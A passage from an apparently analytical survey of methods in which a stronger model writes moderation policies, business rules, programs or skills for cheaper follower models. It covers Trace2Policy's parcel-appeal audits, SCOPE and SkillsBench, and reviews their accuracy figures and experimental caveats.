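The models' accuracy is still limited. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives scores of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller one on a test that required the right verdict under several policies at once. GPT-5 scored 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these scores, because one wrong verdict fails the whole case. If a model applied each of five policies correctly 86% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all five right in only 47% of cases.

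OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a model that reads a written policy, and that reading the policy for every item is slow and expensive. Internally, it uses small classifiers to pick out the content worth checking, but safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing power in some launches. Asking a model about each type of harm separately adds to the expense. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested Shieldstral on the social network Bluesky's policy this way, making ten calls per post and including the full policy in each. Developers still build both classifiers that read a policy at run time and classifiers that don't. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard, which received a 14-category policy in the prompt, with a new model that receives no policy at run time.

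A model can also write the policy without labelled cases. The system in *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drafts moderation rules from a short description of the domain and a series of web searches. When two small models applied the rules, its drafts were competitive with expert-written sections in several domains. Searching the web makes sense for hate speech or self-harm, because people have published a great deal about them, but it is unlikely to work for a company's unwritten habits.

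### Recovering rules from auditors' decisions

SF Express, a large Chinese parcel carrier, had unwritten rules of this kind. When someone appeals against a finding of liability for a damaged parcel, an auditor approves or rejects the appeal and assigns it a category. For *Trace2Policy*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded two auditors' screens, clicks and typing over 555 cases. One model turned 476 of the recordings into structured records, and another used those records to write a first draft of the rules. The rule document has 62 rules in five text files, covering 41 situations.

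The refinement loop runs the rules on labelled cases and sorts each error into one of three types:

- MISSING: no rule covers the case.
- WRONG: a rule covers the case but gives the wrong action.
- CONFLICT: several rules apply and give different actions.

The loop then groups errors by cause, writes one patch per group, and puts the patches through a regression gate. In the fifth round, six errors had two causes, and two patches fixed four of the errors. Zha and colleagues argue that grouping also limits damage. If every patch has a 10% chance of breaking something, two patches will cause 0.2 breakages on average and six will cause 0.6. This assumes that a patch for a group is no riskier than a patch for one case, which may be optimistic because a broader rule affects more cases.

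None of the three types covers bad labels, yet Zha and colleagues attribute about 40% of the errors that remained after refinement to ambiguous labels. On the cases used for refinement, those errors would account for about eight percentage points of accuracy that no rule change could properly recover.

Over eight rounds, the analysis uncovered three "trap rules", conventions that the auditors followed but no document described.

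The audit screen shows a parcel's current liability code, not the original, and a reviewer may have changed it from "packaging damage" to "shared liability" during the same appeal. A rule added in round three treated the shared-liability code as a reason to reject. In round five, accuracy fell from 90% to 70%. The new rule was to judge by the reviewer's description of the action taken and ignore the current code.

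Another trap was the prefix "C:" in a reviewer's comment, which meant that the reviewer was reassigning liability, and this amounted to approving the appeal. The last trap was that headquarters might respond to an appeal with something other than what the appellant had asked for. Under the rules, this had counted as accepting the claim, but the auditors did not count it that way.

These traps are good examples of private conventions that a writer can't guess from general knowledge. The accuracy figures alone are weak evidence for them, since six errors at 70% accuracy means a batch of 20 cases, and each round used a new batch. It is more convincing that several errors had the same specific cause. But people diagnosed the errors in these rounds, which took about 70 expert-hours, so this isn't evidence that a model would have found the traps. Zha and colleagues compared the refined rules with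 the first draft and with worked examples, but not with rules written after interviewing the auditors about odd cases.

### Accuracy with and without the rules

On the 111 cases used for refinement, five followers averaged 78.9% accuracy on the approve-or-reject decision with the refined rules. They averaged 70.3% with no rules, 69.2% with the first draft and 73.3% with five worked examples. The auditors had approved 80 of the 111 appeals, so a program that always approved would have scored 72.1%, better than the followers with no rules or with the first draft. The refined rules beat that baseline, but people had written them from these same cases.

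The next table gives accuracy on 139 held-out cases, with Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as followers.

| Rules | Opus, decision | Opus, category | Haiku, decision | Haiku, category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 36.7% | 84.2% | 37.4% |
| First draft | 74.1% | 36.7% | 77.0% | 35.3% |
| Refined by people | 77.2% | 48.0% | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| Refined by a model | 80.6% | 50.4% | 81.3% | 50.1% |
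| Always approve | 77.0% | – | 77.0% | – |

Both followers made the approve-or-reject decision most accurately without rules. The rules refined by people did about as well as approving every appeal. Category accuracy, however, rose from about 37% to about 50% with rules. The categories belong to the company's own scheme of 17 outcome codes, so a follower has more to learn from the rules about categories than about whether an appeal sounds justified.

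The rules refined by people also changed the kind of error Opus made, which accuracy doesn't show. About 32 of the 139 appeals deserved rejection. The published precision and recall imply that Opus caught about 18 of them with no rules and wrongly rejected 10 good appeals. With the refined rules, it caught about 29 but wrongly rejected about 28. According to a comment in the carrier's code, staff can review a wrong rejection, but an approval is irreversible. If so, the carrier may reasonably prefer the refined rules even though they make Opus less accurate.

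### Harm from the first draft

The unrefined rules cost Opus 8.6 points and Haiku 7.2. Zha and colleagues call this "authority displacement", meaning that a capable model defers to an explicit rule even where its own judgment would have been better. The effect on six followers, on the same 139 cases, was:

| Follower | Change in points | Accuracy without rules and with the first draft |
|---|---|---|
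| Opus 4.6 | −8.6 | 82.7% to 74.1% |
| Haiku 4.5 | −7.2 | 84.2% to 77.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 | −3.6 | 81.3% to 77.7% |
| MiniMax | +0.7 | 66.2% to 66.9% |
| GLM-5 | +3.8 | 82.0% to 85.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | +22.8 | 50.4% to 73.2% |

The pattern broadly fits the explanation, except that GLM-5 gained from the rules even though it was nearly as accurate as Opus without them. The draft raised Opus's wrong rejections from about 10 to 24, while the number of bad appeals Opus caught barely changed. It seems to have given Opus poor reasons to reject rather than impaired its judgment generally.

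Kimi's large gain has a similar explanation. Without rules, it got about 69 cases wrong. At most 32 of those could be bad appeals that it approved, so it must have wrongly rejected at least 37 good ones. Any text that made it approve more often would have helped. Even with the draft, it scored below the 77.0% it would have got by approving every appeal.

### Letting a model refine the rules

Zha and colleagues then automated the refinement. Kimi K2.5 diagnosed the errors and wrote the patches, and Opus applied the rules. The stronger model usually writes the guidance, but here Kimi was far worse than Opus at deciding cases unaided. This suggests that a model can write useful patches from labelled errors without being good at the task itself, though they didn't compare Kimi with other models as the writer.

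Each run had eight rounds of 15 cases. Before applying a patch, the program checked that the text Kimi's patch would edit appeared exactly once in the file. In one run it rejected 11 of 35 first attempts, and about half of those passed after one retry. The regression gate then reran the previous round's 15 cases and undid the new patches if accuracy fell by more than 2%. One case in 15 is 6.7%, so a net loss of even one case triggered the gate.

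A run took two to three hours and cost $5 to $10 in model calls, while the manual version took about 70 expert-hours. The cost doesn't include the labels, which the auditors had already produced as part of their work.

All three runs reached a best score of 93.3% (14 out of 15) on a validation batch. Opus scored 82.0%, 75.5% and 84.2% on the 139 cases using the rules from these runs. Fifteen cases were evidently too few to tell a good rule document from a mediocre one.

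The automated loop may have already used some of the 139 cases. Zha and colleagues describe them as clean, but by their account the loop's case pool excluded only the 40 they had originally set aside, and the other 99 came from the same larger collection. On the original 40, category accuracy averaged over five followers was 36.4% with the first draft, 38.8% with the automated rules and 52.2% with the rules refined by people. The followers differ from those in the main test, so these results don't prove that the loop had used any of the other 99 cases, but the category gain is better established for the rules refined by people than for the automated ones.

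The regression gate also helped less than expected. Removing it left decision accuracy about the same and raised category accuracy by about five points, so the deployed configuration omits it. The gate checked only the approve-or-reject decision, so it may have discarded patches that improved the categories. Practitioners made a much larger mistake when they replaced the 62 rules with a decision tree of four. The tree was far easier to read, but average accuracy fell to 66.8% on the refinement cases and 67.5% on the 40 held-out ones. Testing the change on a fixed set of cases would still have caught the drop.

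### The hearsay test

Mitra and Mahmud's objection that errors on held-out cases informed a round of refinement applies to a different experiment, on the hearsay task. In that experiment, Zha and colleagues refined a set of legal rules by hand using 30 cases and kept 64 for testing. They state in an appendix that the first round of refinement also drew on Opus's errors on the 64 test cases. Three follower models averaged 80.7% without rules, 83.9% with the first draft and 92.2% after two rounds of refinement.

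Opus got about five more cases right with the revised rules than with the first draft. It had made seven errors with that draft, and the people revising the rules could see all of them, so much of the improvement could come from having seen the test. When the automated version refined rules for a hearsay test of 61 cases, accuracy fell from 74.9% to 72.7%. Over four public tasks, including loan decisions and unfair contract terms, the first draft added 7.0 points on average and automated refinement added only another 1.0. These tasks involve fewer private conventions than the carrier's audits, which may be why a first draft already contained most of what was useful.

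### Rules compiled into code

At SF Express, a person turned the rules into 1,193 lines of Python for the production system and revised the code over 22 days as new errors came in. The program makes no model calls and approves any appeal that its rules can't settle.

| Cases | Number | Always approve | Compiled rules | Rejections caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to develop the code | 993 | 74.6% | 79.6% | 39% |
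| Collected before the 22 days | 1,462 | 76.6% | 77.3% | 29% |
| From a later week | 894 | 74.6% | 76.8% | 34% |

The best-known figure, 79.6%, comes from the development cases. The 1,462 earlier cases are a fairer test, since none of the changes could have targeted them. The program beat automatic approval on those cases by 0.7 points, or about ten cases, which is well within the margin of error. It caught only 29% of the bad appeals, though automatic approval would have caught none.

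Opus scored 69.8% on the development cases when it received the refined rules as a prompt, 9.8 points below the code. Zha and colleagues do not attribute this difference to the use of code alone, because the Python also had 22 more days of work. Approving unsettled cases by default was particularly valuable where three-quarters of appeals succeed. When they sent those cases to Opus instead, accuracy fell by 1.0, 2.9 and 4.3 points on the three sets, and wrong rejections on the 1,462 cases rose from 59 to 140.

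Turning prose into code can also lose rules. On the 139 held-out cases from the earlier tests, the program scored only 74.1% and missed 23 bad appeals. A model working from the written rules had caught 22 of them. One written rule said that an earlier audit finding stands unless the appellant brings new evidence, but nobody had put that rule into the relevant part of the program.

### Auditors who see the advice

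The production labels may also be biased towards the system's recommendations. Human auditors still decided every case, but they saw the recommendation first, and people tend to accept a suggestion they have already seen, an effect known as anchoring.

Suppose auditors working alone would agree with the system in a share a of cases, and that seeing its advice changes their minds in a share h of the rest. The measured accuracy is then

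$$a + h(1-a)$$

If a is 70% and h is 20%, the system appears to be 76% accurate. That six-point difference would be larger than the compiled rules' lead over automatic approval. Nobody knows the value of h at SF Express, and Zha and colleagues call anchoring the most important caveat about using such labels for evaluation.

Anchoring can also stop the rules from improving. The production loop starts a new round of refinement when it has accumulated at least five errors with the same cause. An auditor who accepts bad advice keeps that error out of the count, and the case later appears to confirm the rule. Zha and colleagues propose having auditors decide some cases without seeing the recommendation, which would measure the effect and provide cleaner labels.

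### SCOPE

*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) also compiles a policy into a program, but keeps a small model for the parts that need judgment. The model answers narrow questions, usually yes or no. Ordinary code handles exact tasks such as counting words, selects the text each question applies to, and combines the answers into a verdict.

One of their policies, for customer support, requires an agent to pass a customer to a human if the customer raises the same unresolved request at least three times. The task is to decide whether the agent acted correctly. The compiled program uses two questions. The first is whether the customer repeated a request that often, judged from the whole conversation. The second is whether the agent's last reply connected the customer with a person. The code returns True if the two answers match. Someone who disputes a verdict can see which answer produced it.

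Claude Opus 4.8 writes the program from the policy and between 39 and 103 human-labelled examples. It starts with the whole policy as a single question and runs the program with the small model as the follower. It traces each error back to the answer or line of code that caused it, then rewords or splits a question or changes the code. Every change must be justified by a clause of the policy, not just by a phrase in one example.

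The loop also generates new cases on which the program and the policy might disagree. Opus labels each case again without seeing its intended label, and the case enters the training set only if the two labels match. Removing the generated cases lowered accuracy by four to six points on three of four tasks and made no difference on the fourth.

The table gives results with GPT-5.4 nano, the weakest follower. The Coaching task is to audit another model's verdicts on fitness messages. Escalation uses the support policy. The Plan task is to check research plans buried in long records, and the Tile-match task is to identify which items on a screen a user means. Tile-match scores measure the overlap between the chosen and correct sets of items. AFlow searches for programs that combine several model calls.

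| Method | Coaching | Escalation | Plan | Tile-match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy used as the prompt | 60% | 56% | 59% | 38% |
| GEPA | 58% | 61% | 66% | 55% |
| MIPROv2 | 69% | 57% | 58% | 56% |
| AFlow | 83% | 86% | 75% | 68% |
| SCOPE | 85% | 82% | 87% | 78% |

SCOPE's advantage over GEPA shrinks with a stronger follower. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, GEPA scored between 86% and 89% on the four tasks and SCOPE between 89% and 95%. The comparison also puts prompt optimisation at a disadvantage, because Mazza and Levi switched off reasoning in the followers and allowed them to return only a label. A follower given a single prompt therefore had to apply the whole policy in one step, whereas SCOPE could divide the decision into several questions. AFlow's instructions could still elicit some intermediate reasoning, which may partly explain its strong results.

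Mazza and Levi also ran the programs written for GPT-5.4 nano on five open-weight models, whose accuracy rose by 13 to 22 points on average compared with using the policy as a prompt. The best of these models came close to large reasoning models, and cost 9 to 47 times less to run than Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding the cost of writing the program. Over five runs of Tile-match, the two best open models changed their answer at least once on 5% to 7% of cases, compared with 26% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 37% for GPT-5.5. Consistency matters for a policy people can contest, because two customers with the same complaint should get the same decision.

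SCOPE avoids anchored auditors by treating the policy itself as the authority, but somebody still has to interpret the policy. In one generated case, a customer asks for a refund because a blender hasn't arrived, then reports that the tracking page shows a signed delivery and asks for the refund twice more. When repeated requests are counted, the policy excludes any message that brings "new information that changes the situation". Opus treated the signed delivery as such information, so by its count the customer had not yet made the same request three times. The program counted all three messages because the customer wanted the same refund throughout. Mazza and Levi treat this as the program's error, but the rule could just as well be ambiguous. The case had passed the check for matching labels, but both labels came from Opus. The company would have to decide which reading it wanted and write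 that into the policy.

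## Why a cheaper model might apply guidance from a stronger one

In SCOPE, Claude Opus 4.8 writes a program once, and the much cheaper GPT-5.4 nano answers the program's questions on every case. The hope behind this division of labour is that a short text can pass on some of the stronger model's competence. The argument has four premises:

1. Some of the follower's errors come from missing knowledge or a missing procedure, not from missing ability.
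2. What is missing fits in a short text.
3. A stronger model is better than a weaker one at finding what is missing and stating it.
4. The follower can understand the text and apply it.

Guidance corrects an error only if all of these conditions hold for it, so their effects multiply. Suppose the follower gets a share e of cases wrong, and a short text could prevent a share m of those errors. The writer finds and states what is needed for a share w of the preventable errors, and the follower applies it correctly to a share a of those. If the guidance also breaks right answers in a share b of all cases, accuracy changes by

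$$e\,m\,w\,a - b$$

With e at 40%, m at 50%, w at 80%, a at 75% and nothing broken, accuracy rises by 12 points. A weaker writer with w at 60% would still raise it by 9 points. In this example, most of the gain comes from having guidance at all, and only 3 points come from the stronger writer.

### A convention, a skipped check and a long calculation

The recalled kettle is a case of missing information. The follower hasn't been given the rule that the shop's staff treat messages about the kettle as urgent, but one sentence would supply it, and the rule is easy to apply. A stronger model has no more information about the recall than a weaker one, though it might be better at working out the rule from labelled messages. If a member of staff mentions the recall, that advantage disappears, because anyone can write the sentence down.

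Now suppose each message comes with a record of the customer's order, and the follower often answers without checking whether the parcel has left. It is able to check, because it reads the record correctly when asked directly. The guidance could be as short as "First state whether the order has left." There is a better case here for having a stronger model write the guidance, since it would probably make the check itself and notice when the follower didn't. But it could still miss the fault, as GPT-4o-mini did with the prompt that asked for an answer before the working. The follower may also keep skipping the step despite the guidance.

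A long calculation is different. Say a customer disputes a bill with 100 charges and refunds, and the follower has to add them up without a calculator. It already knows how to add, so an explanation of addition supplies nothing new. If it gets each step right with probability q, and its errors are independent, it completes n steps correctly with probability

$$q^n$$

A follower that gets each step right 99% of the time gets 100 steps in a row right only 37% of the time. Guidance can help only by making each step more reliable or by reducing the number of steps. Telling the follower to write down a running total might make each step more reliable. A script that adds the charges reduces the number of steps, since the follower only has to run it. Skills can include scripts, so a stronger model could still help with this case by writing code instead of an explanation.

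A developer can often tell these cases apart by giving the follower the missing fact or asking it to do the missing step on its own. If it still fails, better instructions probably won't be enough.

### Training on the stronger model's answers

Another way to use a stronger model is distillation, which means fine-tuning the smaller model on the stronger model's answers to many cases. OpenAI suggested this for high-volume moderation.

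Distillation can transfer knowledge that is too long for a short text or that the stronger model can't put into words. Thousands of the stronger model's decisions about sarcasm may convey a judgement that a page of rules couldn't. Practice may also make the smaller model more reliable at each step of a calculation. But if the stronger model has no information about the kettle recall, it will label messages about it wrongly and the smaller model will learn its mistakes. Like any fine-tuning, distillation also has to be repeated when a rule changes, whereas a developer using written guidance can delete the sentence about kettles as soon as the recall ends.

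A written rule therefore suits a few explicit conventions that may change, while distillation suits a stable skill that is hard to describe. The experiments below compare guidance with no guidance, or one piece of guidance with another, so they don't measure how much accuracy a developer loses by choosing written guidance instead of training.

### Human-curated skills

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills help agents on 87 tasks in eight domains, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Most of the tasks would take a specialist at least an hour. The study tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and files. Each combination attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without, and hidden test code graded each attempt as a pass or fail.

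The average pass rate rose 16.6 points, from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every configuration improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. Contributors had taken the skills from public repositories or their own experience, and a screening step rejected skills that gave away solutions. The experiment therefore tests whether models can follow good guidance, but not whether a stronger model can write it.

The pattern of gains supports the idea that missing knowledge causes many errors. On one intrusion-detection task, every attempt without the skill failed, while 81.5% of attempts with it passed. Skills added 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics and operations research, where models have probably learned more of the standard procedures in training. But the average gain is higher than a developer should expect on an arbitrary task, because Li and colleagues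 rejected tasks where skills made no measurable difference. They also had no control in which agents received irrelevant text of the same length.

Short skills also did well. Tasks improved by 19.0 points with compact skills and 21.5 with standard-length ones, compared with 14.5 with detailed skills and 0.7 with comprehensive documentation. Each task came with its own skills, so the tasks may explain some of this difference. In a sample of about 767,000 public skills, the main instruction file had a median length of roughly 1,200 tokens, so people evidently think a few pages can hold many useful instructions.

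Skills could partly make up for a weaker model. MiniMax M2.7 passed 34.9% of attempts with skills, slightly more than the stronger GLM 5.1 without them (32.7%). But stronger models can use the same skills, and GPT-5.5's lead over MiniMax M2.7 in the same harness barely changed, from 33.4 points without skills to 32.4 with them. The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained the least. The skills seem to have supplied knowledge that both weak and strong models lacked, but did little to reduce the difference in their ability.

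### A library written by GPT-4o

In *SKILL-DISCO*, Guo, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a model write the skills. One of their test environments was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as finding an object and heating it. GPT-4o built the skill library from successful runs on 200 training tasks. It rewrote each run as a program, split the program into subgoals and grouped subgoals that followed the same procedure. It then turned the common procedures into Python functions. The library excluded functions that kept failing on separate tasks.

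Only five functions remained. A typical procedure is to visit each likely place, open it if possible, look for the object and take it when found. Guo and colleagues gave the same library to several followers and tested them on 134 new household tasks. They built a second library for WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, and tested it on 406 new tasks.

| Follower | ALFWorld without library | ALFWorld with library | WebArena without library | WebArena with library |
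|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.2% | 91.0% | 10.1% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.5% | 98.5% | 21.2% | 23.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.6% | 94.8% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 99.3% | 23.9% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5-chat | 91.0% | 98.5% | 32.5% | 37.0% |

With the library, Qwen3.5-9B scored higher on ALFWorld than GPT-4o did without it, at about a thirtieth of the cost per task. The margin was only three tasks out of 134, so Qwen3.5-9B's 44-point rise from its own score without the library is more impressive. That starting score was below the smaller Qwen3.5-4B's, which suggests that the 9B model had the ability but lacked a good routine.

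This result is weaker evidence for written guidance, because the library is code. The follower chooses a function and fills in the details, and the function then carries out the search. Qwen3.5-9B's average number of turns fell from 10.8 to 3.4, which left it fewer chances to make a mistake. Guo and colleagues tested a plain-English version of the procedures only with GPT-4o, which scored 97.0% with it and 96.3% with no library, so we don't know how much that version would have helped Qwen.

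The gains on WebArena were much smaller, and GPT-4o-mini didn't improve. Household tasks in ALFWorld repeat a few procedures with predictable results, while websites vary more. Guo and colleagues expect no benefit for tasks like reading comprehension, where success doesn't depend on a repeatable series of actions.

The way GPT-4o wrote the skills also mattered. When it wrote them from each successful run separately, without grouping similar procedures, it produced 43 overlapping skills. Its own success rate was 53.0% with that library, compared with 96.3% without a library.

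### Whether stronger writers do better

A strong model can write poor guidance when it has little information to work from. In part of the SkillsBench study, Li and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to write their own skills before solving each task. All three scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than they did with no skills. Some of the skills were confidently wrong, some were never read, and writing them took effort away from the task. The models were writing for themselves from general knowledge, with no record of a follower's errors to learn from.

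A fairer test gives several writers the same kind of evidence about the same follower. *Beyond Prompts* (Zhao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) came close to this, with six different writers and GPT-5.4-mini as the follower. The writers could edit the prompt and add small pieces of code to check or correct the follower's tool calls. For example, one piece of code renamed the argument "expression" to the required "math_expression".

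The table shows the average improvement on new cases, in percentage points. BFCL tests whether a model calls software functions exactly as required. In τ²-Retail, an agent serves simulated customers, and a task counts as solved only if all four attempts succeed.

| Writer | BFCL | τ²-Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +14.2 | +14.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +9.7 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | +9.8 | +19.3 |
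| Kimi K2.5 | +2.2 | +15.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder | +2.0 | +3.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −1.5 | +16.7 |

On BFCL, the three strongest writers were clearly ahead. On τ²-Retail, GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better than Opus, although their 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (10.8 to 27.0 points and 8.4 to 19.9). The Sonnet result on τ²-Retail is also uncertain, because Zhao and colleagues list the same average, interval, best run and worst run in a separate comparison of followers, where the writer is Opus. If those figures belong to Opus, it had the best result on both tests.

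A stronger writer may also need a method that gives it enough information to reason about. In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling*, Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues (2026) developed a loop in which a program runs the follower on the whole training set. A model explains each failure, and the program groups the explanations into a report of recurring faults. The writer revises the prompt after reading this report and all the earlier ones.

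The researchers tested four writers with this method (RPT) and three other methods, always with GPT-4.1 as the follower. The table gives average scores over three sets of problems: HotpotQA, LiveBench-Math and Formula, which tests numerical reasoning in a specialised domain. The methods started from different prompts, so comparing writers within a column is more reliable than comparing methods.

| Writer | RPT | ACE | GEPA | MIPRO |
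|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.3 | 71.2 | 61.5 | 63.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 68.5 | 71.6 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.1 | 70.4 | 62.9 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.7 | 68.7 | 61.9 | 60.0 |

With RPT, guidance written by GPT-5 scored 5.8 points higher on average than guidance written by GPT-5-mini. With GEPA the difference was 0.2 points, and with ACE GPT-5-mini was slightly ahead. RPT's reports cover the whole training set and the history of earlier revisions, while GEPA normally gives the writer three examples at a time, which may limit how much a stronger writer can improve the guidance. But more than half of GPT-5's advantage with RPT came from one set of problems, Formula, where its guidance scored 84.0 and GPT-5-mini's scored 74.0. GPT-4.1 is also not a small model, and it may be no weaker than GPT-5-mini or Flash-Lite.

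In *ESPO*, Liu and colleagues replaced the writer, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the older open model Qwen2.5-32B. ESPO's average score over seven tasks fell from 74.7% to 67.8%, with a drop on every task. GEPA's average fell by a similar amount, from 70.9% to 63.5%. Sonnet 4.5 remained the follower throughout, so the experiment compares a writer as strong as the follower with a weaker one. The seed prompts were deliberately weak, averaging 31.1%, and ESPO with Qwen as the writer still achieved 84% of the improvement it achieved with Sonnet, so even a modest writer can fix an obviously bad prompt.

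Liu and colleagues also had Sonnet 4.5 write for four other followers, including the much smaller Gemma 3 12B. Gemma's average rose from 54.8% to 66.5%, but most of the gain came from one task whose seed prompt told the model to refuse to answer. On the other six tasks, Gemma gained an average of 1.8 points. A strong writer may therefore add little for a small follower once the prompt is reasonable, though Liu and colleagues didn't try a weaker writer with Gemma. The software company Databricks found in its own comparison that a stronger writer added only 0.3 points.

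### Skills from smaller models

In *WikiSkill*, Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2026) had models of different sizes develop skills from their own attempts at tasks, then gave those skills to other models. In each round, the system records recurring failures and successful strategies in a set of notes called a wiki. It uses the notes to propose a change to one skill, and keeps the change only if the validation score rises. It keeps the notes even when it rejects a change, so later proposals can avoid repeating that change.

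The next table shows how Qwen-3.5-9B performed with skills from different sources, averaged over three runs of the whole process. The tasks involved mathematics (LiveMath), web search (SealQA), spreadsheets (SpreadSheet) and questions about long documents (OfficeQA).

| Source of the skills | LiveMath | SealQA | SpreadSheet | OfficeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 26.3% | 24.3% | 35.9% |
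| Qwen-3.5-4B | 61.0% | 40.4% | 25.0% | 40.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B itself | 56.3% | 43.1% | 33.6% | 40.5% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 59.1% | 40.4% | 50.5% | 39.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.0% | 39.6% | 48.8% | 40.5% |

On spreadsheets, skills from the two stronger models roughly doubled the follower's accuracy, while those from the 4B model hardly helped. On the other three tasks, the 4B model's skills were the best on average, at 47.2%, compared with 46.5% for the 27B model's and 44.4% for Gemini's. Stronger writers had the clearest advantage on spreadsheets and BFCL, which depend on exact code and exact function calls. A general procedure for mathematics problems may be easier to find.

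The 4B model's spreadsheet skills also contained workarounds for its own difficulties, such as running Python in single-line commands. When Gemini 3.5 Flash used those skills, its accuracy fell from 50.5% to 18.1%, partly because the workarounds kept it from writing complete scripts.

A model can also discover a procedure that it can't carry out. The skills that the 4B model wrote for long documents lowered its own score from 30.2% to 28.5%, but raised the 27B model's from 42.1% to 52.9%. Tang and colleagues found that smaller models tended to lose track of the search instructions in a long document and go back to their usual way of reading. Writing useful guidance is evidently a separate ability from following it, and a model may be better at writing it.

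In WikiSkill, the source model supplied both the experience and the skills, so the results can't show which made a difference. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) varied the experience by updating skills with records of different models' attempts at workplace tasks, then measured how well the skills transferred across models. Skills based on attempts by a mixture of models reached 73.1% accuracy, while those based on one model's attempts ranged from 36.0% to 59.4%. Skills based on weaker models' attempts also transferred better than those based on stronger models' attempts.

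This doesn't show that weaker models write better guidance, because the source model only supplied the attempts that the writer read. Belikova and colleagues suggest that imperfect attempts give the writer useful evidence. A strong model that always checks whether a parcel has left gives the writer no reason to mention the check, while a weaker model's mistakes draw attention to it. SKILL-DISCO learns only from successful runs and still did very well on household tasks, so mistakes are not always necessary. They probably matter more when the follower's usual errors are hard to predict.

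The same study gives some direct evidence that model-written guidance can help small models. Each skill had two versions, one adapted by hand from public sources and one drafted by a language model as a broader reference. The models tested with these skills ranged from Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-9B to GPT-5.4, and each made a single attempt with the skill in its prompt and no tools. The table shows the share of attempts by the two small models that passed every test, averaged over the four job roles in which skills mattered most.

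| Follower | No skill | Handcrafted skill | Model-written skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 14.5% | 17.0% | 22.1% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 12.0% | 12.9% | 17.8% |

The model-written version was better for both followers in all four roles. The two versions differed in scope as well as authorship, so a person who set out to write an equally broad reference might have done as well. Each skill also had only one model-written version, so the comparison can't show whether a stronger or weaker writer would have changed the result.

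### Training a small model to write

In *WST* (Weak-to-Strong Transfer), Ge, Li and Huang (2025) reversed the usual roles by training small models to write instructions for larger ones. A model with 1.5 billion weights wrote instructions for mathematics, and one with 0.5 billion wrote instructions for giving helpful and harmless replies. The larger models were versions of Qwen2.5, Gemma and Llama 3 with 7 or 8 billion weights.

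For each question, the writer produces an instruction and the follower answers K times with that instruction in its prompt. The writer's reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g(m_k) - s$$

where g(m_k) is the score of the follower's k-th answer and s is its average score without the instruction. The reward is positive only if the instruction helped, and reinforcement learning makes the writer more likely to produce instructions of that kind.

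After training, the small writers' instructions worked better in all but one comparison than those from GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, which had no such training. Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose by as much as 98% relative to the baseline. Before training, the small writers' instructions hadn't improved the Qwen followers, and GPT-4o-mini's instructions slightly lowered performance on two of the three test sets. A model that is good at a task evidently doesn't always write helpful instructions for it. Similarly, in the Trace2Policy experiments, Kimi K2.5 wrote useful patches for Opus even though it was much worse at deciding the cases.

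The mathematics writer was weak mainly in size, since it was a specialist model and may have known more mathematics than the general-purpose Gemma and Llama followers. It also wrote a new instruction for each question, so every question required a call to the writer, and the instruction could include part of the solution. A shop that wants one policy for all its messages would need a writer trained to produce reusable text, like the one Gao and colleagues trained on scores alone. Training such a writer makes most sense where a program can score the follower's answers, because each instruction the writer tries needs several scored answers.

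## When a cheaper model fails to follow the guidance

A follower can have sound guidance in its prompt and still get a case wrong. Suppose a strong model uses the shop's skill for answering messages about late parcels without trouble, and the shop then gives that skill to a cheaper model. The cheaper model could fail for four reasons.

The skill might include an instruction to look up the order and tell the customer where the parcel is. The strong model also checks that the order belongs to the person writing, even though the skill doesn't mention this, while the cheaper model replies without checking. If the skill contains 80 instructions about refunds, tone and wording, the cheaper model might miss a few of them each time. It might also apply a rule to offer a refund after ten days even when the customer has written to say that the parcel has arrived. In other cases, the reply might depend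 on a long sum, which the cheaper model gets wrong however well the skill explains it.

The score doesn't show which of these failures occurred, and each needs a different fix. A developer can investigate by changing one thing and rerunning the same cases.

| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The guidance leaves out a step | Write the step in | The follower takes the step and gets the case right |
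| There are too many instructions | Delete the instructions that have no bearing on the case | The follower keeps the ones that remain |
| A rule overrides better judgment | Take the guidance away | The follower gets the case right unaided |
| The task exceeds the follower's ability | Ask for the difficult step alone, with all the information it needs | The follower still gets it wrong |

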